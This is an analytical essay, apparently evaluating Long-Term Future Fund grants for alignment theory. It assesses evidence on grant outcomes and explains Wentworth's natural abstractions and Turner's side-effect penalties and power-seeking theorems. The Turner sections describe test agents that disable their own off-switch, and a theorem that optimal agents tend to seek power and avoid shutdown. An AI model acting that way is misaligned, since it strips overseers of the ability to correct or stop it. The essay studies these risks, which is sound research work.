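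The two rounds Sempere evaluated included four of the eight theoretical grants, those to Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan, David Girardo and Turner. Outsiders cannot tell how he rated them or whether he excluded any. He told a reader that most individuals pursuing research had done visibly well and that the others seemed to have had vaguer plans, though he said he might be calling those plans vague in hindsight. He also observed that recipients with experience of the work they proposed had done significantly better. That would favour someone like Turner, who had already published on his subject, but only a handful of people in the sample were doing research of any kind.

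Sempere at first found the success rate disappointing, though he thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One commenter had the opposite immediate reaction, that the fund had too many successes and should have taken more risk. Another pointed out that good and bad surprises were about equally common, as one would expect if the managers had judged the odds well.

This disagreement arises partly because Sempere compared each project with its own stated purpose, so a modest project that went slightly better than planned and a theory that changed the whole field could both land in the top category. One reader noted that the table is consistent with 99% of the value coming from a single grant. The fund hoped a few large successes would make up for the rest, so the size of the largest success matters more than how many projects met expectations. Sempere agreed that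 the lack of any measure of total value was a weakness.

### Later evaluations

Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor a large donor had already done something similar. Later evaluators mostly examined how the fund chose its grants. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) describes how Giving What We Can, which advises donors, decided which funds to recommend. Its researchers asked the LTFF for information, identified the questions that would settle their decision, and shared them with the fund's managers for comment before investigating them. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

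The evaluators recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund and split the budget of their own fund for reducing global risks equally between it and Longview's Longtermism Fund. They thought the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and room to use more money. They knew of no clearly better option in the area, but could not find a good reason to prefer the LTFF to Longview's fund. They were judging where additional donations should go, in a field where they admitted they had little expertise, and did not establish whether earlier grants had worked.

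Their main criticisms were that the LTFF took too long to respond to applicants and needed to record more and better reasoning. Poorly recorded reasoning makes later evaluation harder. Sempere could ask whether a project had met the managers' expectations because the managers had usually written them down. For most of the theoretical grants made in 2022 and 2023, an evaluator would have only one sentence, usually describing a topic and not a result.

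In the discussion of the 2022–23 grants, Long-Term Future Fund managers said they were conducting retrospective evaluations and were particularly interested in grants for people learning new skills. They were trying to bring in outside groups to reduce bias, and hoped to have figures to share within a few months. They had already made some lightweight internal checks and thought the skills grants were often useful. These grants are much easier to follow up than theoretical ones, because it is usually clear within a year or two whether a person got the job they trained for.

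The next payout report did describe outcomes for several grants that the Long-Term Future Fund chose to highlight, though none was for conceptual research. One grant paid Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham to work on sparse autoencoders, which pick out interpretable features inside a language model. Linchuan Zhang, the manager who wrote the summary, thought that this line of work, by independent researchers and the AI company Anthropic, included some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field who read an early draft strongly objected that Anthropic had published much more convincing results at about the same time. Zhang found the objection plausible but did not feel qualified to settle it.

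If specialists can disagree this much about experiments on working models, a reviewer working quickly is unlikely to judge a new definition of agency well. The dispute is also about what would have happened without the grants. If a company was about to publish a stronger version anyway, the grants added less than the quality of the research suggests, although they may still have trained people the company could hire.

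EA Funds plans to make the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, easier to evaluate by publishing quarterly reports with breakdowns by subject and grant size and some assessment of impact. The first should appear before the end of 2026. The LTFF had already tried returning to fixed rounds in 2025, partly to give donors clearer feedback on what their money had achieved.

None of this will reveal much about the older grants. Giving What We Can does not extend its 2023 conclusion to the new fund, which has different managers, and expects to evaluate that fund in early 2027 at the soonest (*Effective Altruism Funds*). When the last lead of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it, he similarly described its track record as mostly reflecting particular people's judgement. If he was right, Sempere's ratings are evidence about the committee of 2018 and 2019, and only weak evidence about the managers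 who made most of the theoretical grants.

### What is missing

The public grant records omit or don't name many recipients. In 2022–23, 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the Long-Term Future Fund not to publish reports on their grants. In the following period, the fund withheld the names of 25 recipients and left out another 13 entirely. Those 38 people and projects received $1.32 million, about a quarter of what the fund paid out.

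Some of that money went to theory, including $14,019 to one anonymous person for three months of research and articles on language models, agent foundations and alignment. Outsiders can't look up what that person wrote. Most anonymous grants were small, and managers thought some early-career people did not want to be publicly associated with the movement. By 2024 Zhang had become slightly less willing to make anonymous grants because of their effect on public understanding, though at least one colleague disagreed.

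Much of the available evidence about named recipients comes from the recipients themselves. Their progress reports are useful for establishing what they did, but less useful for judging whether it mattered. A researcher who has spent a year on a framework is in a poor position to judge whether it is worth pursuing, and has a reason not to say that it isn't if they hope for another grant.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Even if most funded theorists went on to do respected work, this would not show that the money helped, because the managers were trying to pick people who would do respected work anyway. In October 2023, for example, the fund paid Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for a study they had already carried out of what happens when an AI optimizes too strongly for an imperfect measure of what people want. The payments cannot have caused that study,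 though they might have encouraged the two men to do more or persuaded others to begin work without waiting for a grant.

The natural comparison group for successful applicants is those who narrowly missed approval. The Long-Term Future Fund had many rejected applicants, having accepted 37.4% of all applications in 2022–23 and 19.3% in the following period. In 2023 it put the average score needed for approval at 2.9, up from a historical range of 2.0 to 2.5. Applicants who averaged 2.8 were probably much like those who averaged 3.0, so if the higher-scoring group did far better in the next few years, the grants would be a likely reason.

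The managers had the material for such a study in the ranked list of applications they used to prepare disguised examples for donors. An outside researcher could in principle use that list in confidence. The result for theory alone would still be unreliable, because only a few of the 17 qualifying grants in 16 months would have been near the threshold, and one grantee's unusually productive or unproductive year could change it.

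The managers also adopted a stricter standard at the end of 2022, which they calculated would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Grants from before and after the change were therefore selected differently, and a difference in their results might have nothing to do with the quality of the managers' judgement.

Finally, an evaluation can come too early. Two years is long enough to see whether a theorist has published anything, but it may not be long enough for other researchers to test a definition, find its flaws and repair or abandon it. A rating given in 2021 could be too low if an ignored idea later became useful, or too high if a celebrated one turned out to contain a mistake.

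### How much an empty record would prove

Suppose that a fund makes 20 theoretical grants, each with an independent 5% chance of leading to a major success. On average, one grant will succeed. But even if the fund chose grants exactly as well as it hoped, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them will.

An empty record is therefore only weak evidence against the way the fund selects its grants. If a donor initially thinks it equally likely that each grant has a 5% chance of success and that none has any chance, 20 failures should lower the donor's probability for the first view from 50% to about 26%. If each grant did have a 5% chance, it would take 59 grants for the probability that all of them failed to drop below one in 20.

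The LTFF's grants were not independent of one another, so failure is even less informative. Several of the 31 grants went to the same people or projects, leaving about 26 separate lines of work. Many also relied on the same advice. Seven of the eight write-ups from 2019 mention MIRI, and three of the 17 summaries from 2022–23 mention SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. The fund gave SERI MATS $316,000, and Wentworth was one of the programme's early mentors.

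Suppose there is an even chance that the shared outlook behind 20 grants is sound. If it is, each grant has a 10% chance of success, and if it isn't, none of them can succeed. Each grant still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of no successes is 56%, compared with 36% if the grants were independent. Delay has a similar effect. If the grants are independent but only a quarter of eventual successes are recognisable within two years, an evaluator looking at the two-year mark has a 78% chance of finding no successes.

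The same arithmetic is a reason not to read too much into a single major success. Twenty independent grants will produce at least one 64% of the time if each has a 5% chance, and 33% of the time if each has a 2% chance. A success would therefore only about double the odds that the chance is 5% rather than 2%, and a donor deciding whether to pay for the next 20 grants would need to know how valuable that success was.

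## John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions

Between November 2019 and January 2024, the LTFF's managers recommended five awards to John Wentworth, worth $495,000 in total. The fund paid $445,000 for four of them and referred the other to a private funder. Wentworth was trying to explain why different minds might arrive at the same concepts, and he hoped people could use those shared concepts to understand and direct AI systems.

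| Date | Sum | Stated purpose | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction for embedded agency | LTFF |
| April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | LTFF |
| Second half of 2021 | $50,000 | Six months of general research | Referred to a private funder |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | One year on applications of natural abstraction | LTFF |
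| January 2024 | $200,000 | One year on natural abstractions, with products as a source of feedback | LTFF |

### Five awards and a recurring plan

Wentworth's first proposal concerned agents that are part of the world they reason about. One puzzle behind it was that an observer can describe an *E. coli* cell swimming towards sugar as wanting sugar and having a model of where it is, but many such descriptions might fit equally well, with no fact about which is right. Wentworth thought that some systems implement a particular probabilistic model in an unambiguous sense, even if only approximately, and that a full answer would need a theory of abstraction. According to Habryka's published summary, Wentworth planned to develop one using real-world systems "for a tight feedback loop".

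The grant supported *Abstraction 2020*, a series of at least twelve posts that credits the LTFF. Most of the posts concern causal diagrams, which show which variables in a system influence which others. They cover how to discard information from a diagram, how existing definitions of causal abstraction compare, and how to describe an agent inside a causal model. The series includes a toy model of a medical sensor and a post of examples, but it is mainly mathematics. Feedback from real systems is less prominent than in the proposal.

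Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, argued for the April 2021 grant. He wrote in the EA Funds report that understanding abstractions would probably help researchers see how AI models work internally. He also thought that whether the hypothesis was true mattered for the whole field's strategy, although he did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his own mind much about it. He would have backed Wentworth even without finding the project exciting, because he wanted researchers with a good record to have "a sort of tenure". His last reason was that he and the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were all very positive about the work, and he considered MIRI researchers good judges of agent foundations.

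The other managers were almost as enthusiastic. Four of the six gave the proposal the highest score on the fund's scale of −5 to +5, one gave a lower score and one did not vote. Even a −5 from the fifth voter would have left the average at 3, above the usual threshold. This was unusually strong support, but it was based partly on the opinions of MIRI researchers, one of whom was making the recommendation.

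Later that year, Hubinger recommended $50,000 for six months of open-ended research. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) explains that the managers sent this proposal to a private funder because such general work might fall outside what a charity could fund. In the same report, Habryka described Wentworth's work as some of the most promising alignment research then being produced. He recommended $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice, though he knew little about Eziz. This was more than either of the grants the LTFF had paid to Wentworth by then.

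The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave shorter explanations for its grants to Wentworth as the grants got larger. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the $180,000 grant in one line of a table. The LTFF's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* describes the $200,000 grant in a single, longer sentence. Those two grants make up 85% of what the LTFF paid Wentworth. In the report on the grants from late 2021, Bergal had written that future reports would probably explain larger grants at more length, but neither of these grants got a longer explanation.

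In 2024, Wentworth planned to build products and use them as feedback to "bridge the theory-practice gap". He then hoped to apply the theory to redirecting the planning processes inside trained models, overseeing AI, designing new systems and a broader theory of agency. He had looked to real-world systems for feedback in 2019 and proposed tools for testing his central claim in 2021. The 2024 plan suggests that those tools had not fully connected the theory to real models.

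The managers shared his concern about feedback. In the 2021 report, one manager, discussing a different researcher, identified a lack of feedback and drift away from the field's real concerns as common dangers of working alone for years. A product could help with both, since customers notice when something does not work. But a product can succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it, so sales alone would be weak evidence for natural abstractions.

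### The hypothesis and its use in alignment

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different minds, human and artificial, converge on similar high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. It combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts can be summarised briefly. The second is that many kinds of learning systems will find those summaries. The third is that ordinary human concepts, such as *tree*, are among them.

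Hubinger's favourite of Wentworth's posts was "Alignment By Default", which argues that if the concepts people use are natural enough, nearly any trained model will form similar ones. A model trained towards a goal people care about would then have some chance of ending up with the intended goal instead of a strange substitute, though Hubinger described this chance only as non-negligible.

The hypothesis could also help if models do not turn out well by default. If researchers found a planning process inside a model, along with the model's concept of a healthy forest, they might be able to make the planner aim at that concept without defining a healthy forest in code. *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?* describes a more ambitious route, in which researchers first resolve their confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values correctly and acts on them. In either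 case, researchers need some assurance that a concept inside the machine matches the human one.

Sharing human concepts would not be enough to align an AI, because alignment also depends on which concepts guide its actions. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns only the concepts a mind has available. An AI could understand exactly what people mean by a healthy forest and still pursue something else, just as a burglar can understand property rights and still steal.

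### Information at a distance

One way to approach the theory, which Filan discussed with Wentworth in 2022, is to consider what information survives over a long distance. For example, a line of people might pass along a message by copying it from one card to the next. The original card shows a circle or a square in red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. Everyone copies the shape correctly, but each person has a one-in-ten chance of switching the colour.

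A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so the original card holds two bits. After one copy, the new card carries about 1.53 bits of information about the original. After ten copies it carries about 1.01 bits, because the shape is intact but the colour is almost useless as evidence. After many copies, someone who wants to know about the original card can ignore everything except the shape.

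The general argument does not depend on shapes or colours. X₀ is the original card and Xₙ is the card after n copies. Each card depends only on the one before it, so copying can lose information about X₀ but cannot add any. Since the amount of information cannot fall below zero, it must approach a limit, and the loss from each copy must shrink towards zero.

Now suppose that no information about X₀ is lost between Xₙ and Xₙ₊₁. Anyone who has seen Xₙ₊₁ learns nothing more about the original by also seeing Xₙ. The reverse is true as well, because Xₙ₊₁ was copied from Xₙ. In symbols,

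P(X₀ | Xₙ) = P(X₀ | Xₙ, Xₙ₊₁) = P(X₀ | Xₙ₊₁).

An observer would thus reach the same probabilities about the original from either card. Those probabilities can be calculated from each card and pass down the line unchanged. This result is called the telephone theorem, after the children's game. It implies that any information that lasts over a very long chain must be carried by a quantity that is, in the limit, perfectly conserved.

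In a sealed box of gas, for example, collisions quickly scramble the information about where each molecule started, but the total energy stays the same. A distant observer can predict a good deal from the energy, the volume and the number of molecules, and would gain little from tracking any single molecule. If the rest of the world resembles the gas, minds that must predict things from far away have a reason to track the same few quantities.

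The theorem leaves open whether the world resembles the gas. If everyone in the line copied the card perfectly, the conserved quantity would be the entire message, and there would be no shorter summary to find. The theorem also doesn't account for how long thinking takes. If each person rewrote the card in a published code that took a century to undo, all the information would survive, but nobody at the end of the line could use it. A mind with limited time might rely on quantities that are easy to calculate, even if they preserve less information.

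### Natural latents

The telephone theorem applies to a chain, but concepts such as *tree* summarise many things at once. The idea of a natural latent covers such cases. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. It is natural, with respect to a chosen set of parts, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, the parts are independent of one another.
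- **Redundancy:** the latent can be recovered from individual parts.

When a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 10,000, the results are strongly related, since 6,100 heads in one batch makes about 6,100 in the other likely. Once the bias is known to be 61%, one batch's result no longer helps predict the other's, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because either batch alone gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

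Each condition rules out answers that the other would allow. The complete list of results from one batch satisfies mediation trivially, because once that batch is known, the other adds no information about it. But nobody could reconstruct the list from the other batch. A constant, such as the number 7, is easy to recover from anything, but knowing it leaves the batches as closely related as before. The bias comes much closer to satisfying both conditions.

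Both conditions hold exactly if the coin has either two heads or two tails. A single flip then reveals which kind of coin it is, and the kind of coin determines every flip in both batches.

### Why two minds would share them

The main attraction of natural latents is that two people who find one in the same data must have found essentially the same thing. Call the two batches X₁ and X₂. Suppose Ana explains them with a latent L that satisfies mediation, and Ben uses a latent L′ that satisfies redundancy exactly. Ben can then calculate L′ from X₁ by some rule f, and also from X₂ by some rule g, and the two answers always agree:

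L′ = f(X₁) = g(X₂).

Given L, the two batches are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ alone is independent of anything calculated from X₂ alone. In particular, f(X₁) is independent of g(X₂) given L. Both equal L′, so L′ is independent of itself given L.

A variable can be independent of itself only if it has no uncertainty left. Suppose L′ is independent of itself given L, and let p be the probability, given L, that L′ takes a particular value. The probability of that event and itself both occurring is p, but independence requires it to be p × p. Since p = p² only when p is 0 or 1, every possible value of L′ is either certain or ruled out once L is known, so L determines L′.

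Ana can thus express Ben's concept in terms of her own. Her latent must contain everything in his, though it might also contain extra detail. If each latent satisfies both conditions, the argument also works in the other direction, and the two latents differ only in their labels. Ana might call the coins "heads" and "tails" where Ben calls them "A" and "B", but their labels can be translated in either direction without loss.

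Neither of them needs to examine the other's internal workings for this to hold. They could use different languages, or one could be a person and the other a neural network. But they must divide the data into the same parts and agree on the probability of every combination of results. Ben's concept must also depend only on the data, which redundancy ensures because he can calculate it from either batch.

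This guarantee would be useful for alignment. If a human concept met the redundancy condition and an AI had a latent that satisfied mediation for the same parts, the AI's latent would have to contain the human concept in some form. Researchers would still have to find the translation, which could be long and complicated, but they would know it existed.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Few things in the world meet either condition perfectly, but the result tolerates small errors because they only add up. Let ε be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once L is known. Let δ₁ be the uncertainty about L′ that remains after seeing X₁, and δ₂ the uncertainty that remains after seeing X₂, all in bits. If L′ has finitely many possible values, the uncertainty about L′ that remains once L is known is at most ε + δ₁ + δ₂.

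The proof takes two lines. H stands for remaining uncertainty and I for shared information, with whatever is already known after the vertical bar:

H(L′ | L) = I(L′; X₁ | L) + H(L′ | L, X₁) ≤ I(L′; X₁ | L) + δ₁

I(L′; X₁ | L) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | L) + I(L′; X₁ | L, X₂) ≤ ε + δ₂

With each error at a hundredth of a bit, at most three hundredths of a bit are lost in translation.

Suppose that every bias of the coin was initially equally likely. Ana thinks in terms of the exact bias, while Ben rounds it to the nearest ten percentage points. Ana's concept satisfies mediation perfectly, so ε is zero. One batch leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Ben's category, mainly because a bias near 45% could round to either 40% or 50%. The bound is therefore about 0.2 bits, but Ana does better because she can determine Ben's category exactly by rounding.

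Ben cannot translate in the other direction. Within any one of his categories, the two batches still share a little over two bits of information, because both reflect the exact bias he has rounded away. Finer categories would improve mediation but worsen redundancy, because the two batches would more often indicate different categories.

Larger batches reduce the error by some measures but not others. A million flips would reduce the standard error of an estimate to a twentieth of a percentage point or less, so the bias is almost fully recoverable from one large batch if the error is measured in percentage points. This is not true if the error is measured in bits, because a second batch of the same size improves the estimate by about half a bit, however large the two batches are. An approximate theorem about natural latents therefore has to specify how it measures error, and a measure that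 suits a proof may not be the one that matters to someone using the concept.

### From the theorem to the world

The uniqueness argument shows that natural latents match if they exist. The hypothesis also requires them to exist for the concepts people care about, and cases where they do not are easy to construct. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. All four combinations of results are possible, so a label that can be calculated from either result alone, and is always the same both ways, must be a constant. Since the two results are correlated, a constant fails mediation, and no exact natural latent exists.

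Real objects may be more like this than like the two-headed coin. A botanist can tell a tree's species from a leaf or a piece of bark, so the species comes close to satisfying redundancy. But a leaf and a piece of bark from the same tree also share the effects of its age, its health and last summer's drought, so they may still be correlated once the species is known. Adding these factors to the latent improves mediation, but may make the latent too detailed to recover from each part, since few people could tell a tree's age from a leaf.

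A defender could reply that the conditions need to hold only well enough for the purpose. The species accounts for most of what a leaf and a piece of bark have in common, and two botanists who use the concept will rarely misunderstand each other. This reply is reasonable for trees, but it is less reassuring if a powerful AI searches hard for ways to satisfy a concept, because it may find the unusual cases where its version differs from the human one.

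The choice of parts matters too. Flipping a coin 10,000 times is enough to estimate its bias well, but a single flip provides very little information about it. The same 20,000 flips therefore contain an approximate natural latent when divided into two large batches, but not when each flip is a separate part. Large batches are an obvious choice for the coin, but one could divide a forest into trees, cells, square metres or seasons, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of these. If two minds choose different parts, they may find different latents without either being wrong.

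Finally, the two minds must agree about the probabilities. Suppose Ben discovers that a machine is flipping the coin in a fixed pattern and can now predict every result. Ana still needs the concept of bias because she cannot see the pattern, but Ben may drop it because he has no uncertainty left for it to explain. He could still work out what Ana means by it. An AI that understood the world far better than people do might be in Ben's position with some human concepts, which is when people would most want a reliable translation.

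The hypothesis is most doubtful for values. Trees have bark and leaves whether or not anyone looks at them, but fairness and dignity may depend on details of human psychology and history. The behaviour of many people could still contain a natural latent from which an AI could learn what those people mean by fairness. But that latent would be a fact about human beings, so an AI would probably learn it only if it had good reason to study them closely.

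### Similar networks as evidence

Researchers can look for convergence more directly in trained neural networks. They can show two networks the same pictures and check whether pictures that produce similar internal activity in one also do so in the other. Close matches between networks with different designs would seem to support the natural abstraction hypothesis.

However, two networks can score highly without abstracting anything. If both stored each picture unchanged, they would agree perfectly about which pictures are similar, yet neither would have summarised anything or formed a concept of a tree. The comparison tests whether two representations resemble each other, whereas mediation and redundancy concern how a representation relates to separate parts of the world.

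The score can also mislead in the opposite direction. One network might store a coin's bias as a percentage, and another might store the same number in a scrambled form. Both would contain the same information, and each form could be translated exactly into the other, but a simple similarity measure could miss this.

Two networks may use the same concepts because they learned from the same collection of pictures, with labels written by people who speak the same language, rather than because of the structure of the world. In that case, their agreement is weak evidence that other networks would learn those concepts. Agreement between networks trained on separate data and for different tasks would be better evidence, especially if people had not written the labels.

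Similar representations therefore support a weaker claim, that systems trained in similar ways on similar data tend to organise that data similarly. This would still be useful, because a researcher who learned to find the concept of a tree in one model could expect the method to work on similar models. But Wentworth's uses of natural abstractions in alignment depend on machines and people having matching concepts, and on that match lasting as machines become more capable.

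In a test closer to the theory, researchers would first choose the parts, such as several photographs of one scene taken from different positions. They would then look for a variable inside one network that could be estimated from any single photograph, and check whether it accounted for most of what the network could predict about one photograph from another. If they found such variables in two networks trained on different data, they could measure the errors and check whether translation between the variables was as accurate as the bound requires. The test could also fail for other reasons, such as a poor choice of parts, so one failure would not refute the hypothesis.

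### What the LTFF's money paid for

*Abstraction 2020* is the clearest product of an LTFF grant, because the series credits the fund by name and matches the proposal's subject. For the later grants, the link has to be inferred from dates. Filan published his interview with Wentworth in May 2022, when the managers had recommended $115,000 for Wentworth but had not yet made either of the two large grants. The topics included information at a distance, abstractions, probability in deterministic universes, and selection theorems, which describe the kinds of agents that tend to emerge in a wide range of environments. Wentworth had therefore developed at least the outline of these ideas on the three smaller awards and whatever savings or other income he had.

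The LTFF also helped to spread Wentworth's ideas. In the same round as his grant for testing tools, it gave $5,280 for technical support for Filan's podcast, and in January 2023 it gave Filan another $23,544 to make 12 more episodes. In September 2022 it gave David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi $26,342 for six months' work on modularity, which their summary described as a subproblem of selection theorems.

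Wentworth also influenced the fund's decisions. When Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, assessed a $167,480 proposal for research on detecting dishonesty in AI systems, strong references from Wentworth and another researcher made him much more excited about it. He also valued Joseph Bloom's $50,000 project on the inner workings of a small model, partly as a first step towards "retargeting the search", which closely resembles the first application in Wentworth's 2024 plan. Larsen thought researchers would need to understand much more about how such models optimise before the approach could work. These decisions show that people close to the fund found Wentworth's ideas useful for choosing projects, but not that the ideas are correct.

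The public records do not connect either of the two large grants to a particular theorem or product. The 2024 grant covered one year, and other funding followed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends that the donor Jaan Tallinn give $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by his collaborator David Lorell. Together these sums are larger than all the LTFF's grants to Wentworth combined. Of Wentworth's $258,000, $200,000 had been awarded before the round was complete. Both recommendations are for general support and do not specify what research the money was meant to produce, but the credit for work it made possible belongs to Tallinn, not the LTFF.

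By 2025, a separate group of evaluators was willing to give Wentworth more than the LTFF ever had in a single grant, so someone else might have funded his work in 2024 if the LTFF had refused. But in November 2019, he had been out of his old job for about a year and was only beginning to be known. If the LTFF changed the course of his research, it may have done so with its first grant, which was for $30,000.

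## Alex Turner's work on side effects and power-seeking

The LTFF gave Alex Turner $30,000 in April 2019 so that he could spend more time on his doctoral thesis at Oregon State University. He already had an income from teaching, and he planned to write about corrigibility and mild optimisation, the problem of building an AI that pursues a goal without going to extremes. By the time he finished in 2022, he had published a method for limiting an AI's side effects and a mathematical theory of why AI agents might seek power, but he had come to doubt the value of both.

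Habryka, who recommended the grant, admired how Turner worked but expected little from his subject, impact measures. Turner, posting online as TurnTrout, quoted those doubts in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* and asked other researchers for their arguments against the approach, which was the kind of habit Habryka had wanted to encourage.

Turner designed the approach before the LTFF funded him. In his application, as quoted by the fund, he said he had designed it the previous summer. His first paper on it appeared in February 2019, a month before the fund paid out. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) acknowledges support from two other organizations, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity.

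### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designers choose the reward, and they may leave something out. A factory robot rewarded only for finished goods has no reason to avoid breaking a machine in its way. Listing every possible kind of damage is impractical, so researchers have looked for a general measure of impact to subtract from the reward.

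Earlier measures compared states of the world before and after an action. Turner instead asked how an action changes what the agent could go on to achieve. His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real one. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

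Here R is the designers' reward, s is the agent's situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Each Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took that action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The designers choose λ, the weight of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each with a value of 10 if the robot waits. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, lowers the first to 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The change is 6 out of a total of 20, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty for the push is about 0.2. If the reward for the robot's task is 1, a slightly longer route around the crate is the better choice.

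The auxiliary goals don't need to include anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to prevent the side effect in a small test world. Their explanation was that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others, as when a broken machine hinders almost any plan that involves the factory.

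They tried the method in five such worlds, each with one tempting mistake. The mistakes were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, and blocking a pallet that was already moving. The full version of AUP avoided all five. An ordinary learning agent made three of them, and an earlier method that penalised only losses in the agent's ability to reach other states made two.

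The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, so penalising only losses does not stop it. When the researchers changed AUP to count only losses, it failed this test but passed the other four.

However, the version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off-switch. It compared acting now with waiting one step, and because it could still disable the switch after waiting, the two options looked almost the same. In the paper's simplified example, at the discount rate used in the tests, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with an actual shutdown would give 250.

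### From small grids to the Game of Life

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to a much harder setting, SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. It has billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The researchers also measured how much it disturbed fragile green patterns, which did not affect its reward.

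They used a single auxiliary goal, which they produced by training a small network to compress images from the agent's random exploration into one number. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard training algorithm, run without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
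| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The last row is the most impressive, because a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state failed there. That penalty prevented more damage than AUP on the second and third tasks, where little changed unless the agent acted, but with it the agent usually earned no reward in the random world.

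The researchers tuned the method on the first task only and used the same settings for the others, which makes the later results more convincing. But they tested the agents on the same levels used for training. The method was also sensitive to the penalty's weight. A somewhat higher weight made the agent more cautious, and a still higher one made it stop moving entirely. The method also couldn't prevent damaging mistakes during training.

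In his posts on impact, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for an extremely wide range of real tasks, at least for agents less capable than people. He was less hopeful about how much this would help the world. In another post, he pointed out that the first developer to set the penalty too low, or to drop it, could undo everyone else's caution. He thought impact measures would at best buy time to find a more lasting solution.

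### A theorem about power

AUP penalises changes in an agent's ability to achieve many goals. Turner next studied that ability itself. Nick Bostrom and others had argued that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as survival and resources. Turner thought this claim, known as instrumental convergence, ought to be provable.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a state s, take a distribution D of possible reward functions, find the best total the agent could get under each one, and average the results:

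POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the highest achievable total under reward function R, and E is the average over D. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its full value. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

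Suppose a robot can shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one final state, where it remains forever. Staying on leads to a junction, where the robot can choose any of three other final states. Every state gets a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties.

If γ is close to 1, the one step spent at the junction hardly matters, so the robot should stay on whenever the highest of the four final rewards is among the three it can reach by doing so. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. With a thousand reachable final states instead of three, the probability would be about 99.9%. If γ is 0, only the next step's reward counts, and each action is optimal with probability 1/2.

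If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. The POWER of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Staying on therefore gives the robot more power and is also more likely to be optimal.

The theorem doesn't depend on this distribution. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to shutdown in 6 of these and to one of the other three states in 18. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements in this way when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action.

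The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, each of which records how often the agent visits each state. It has two conditions:

- The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger.
- The two sets must have no states in common with any other outcome that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

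Then, for any starting distribution of rewards, at least as many rearrangements make the larger set more likely to be optimal as make the smaller set more likely. If the larger set also has an outcome outside the copy that could be uniquely best, then for at least some distributions, strictly more rearrangements favor the larger set. The robot meets both conditions because swapping the shutdown state with one of the other final states gives the copy, two outcomes are left over, and there are no outcomes outside the two sets.

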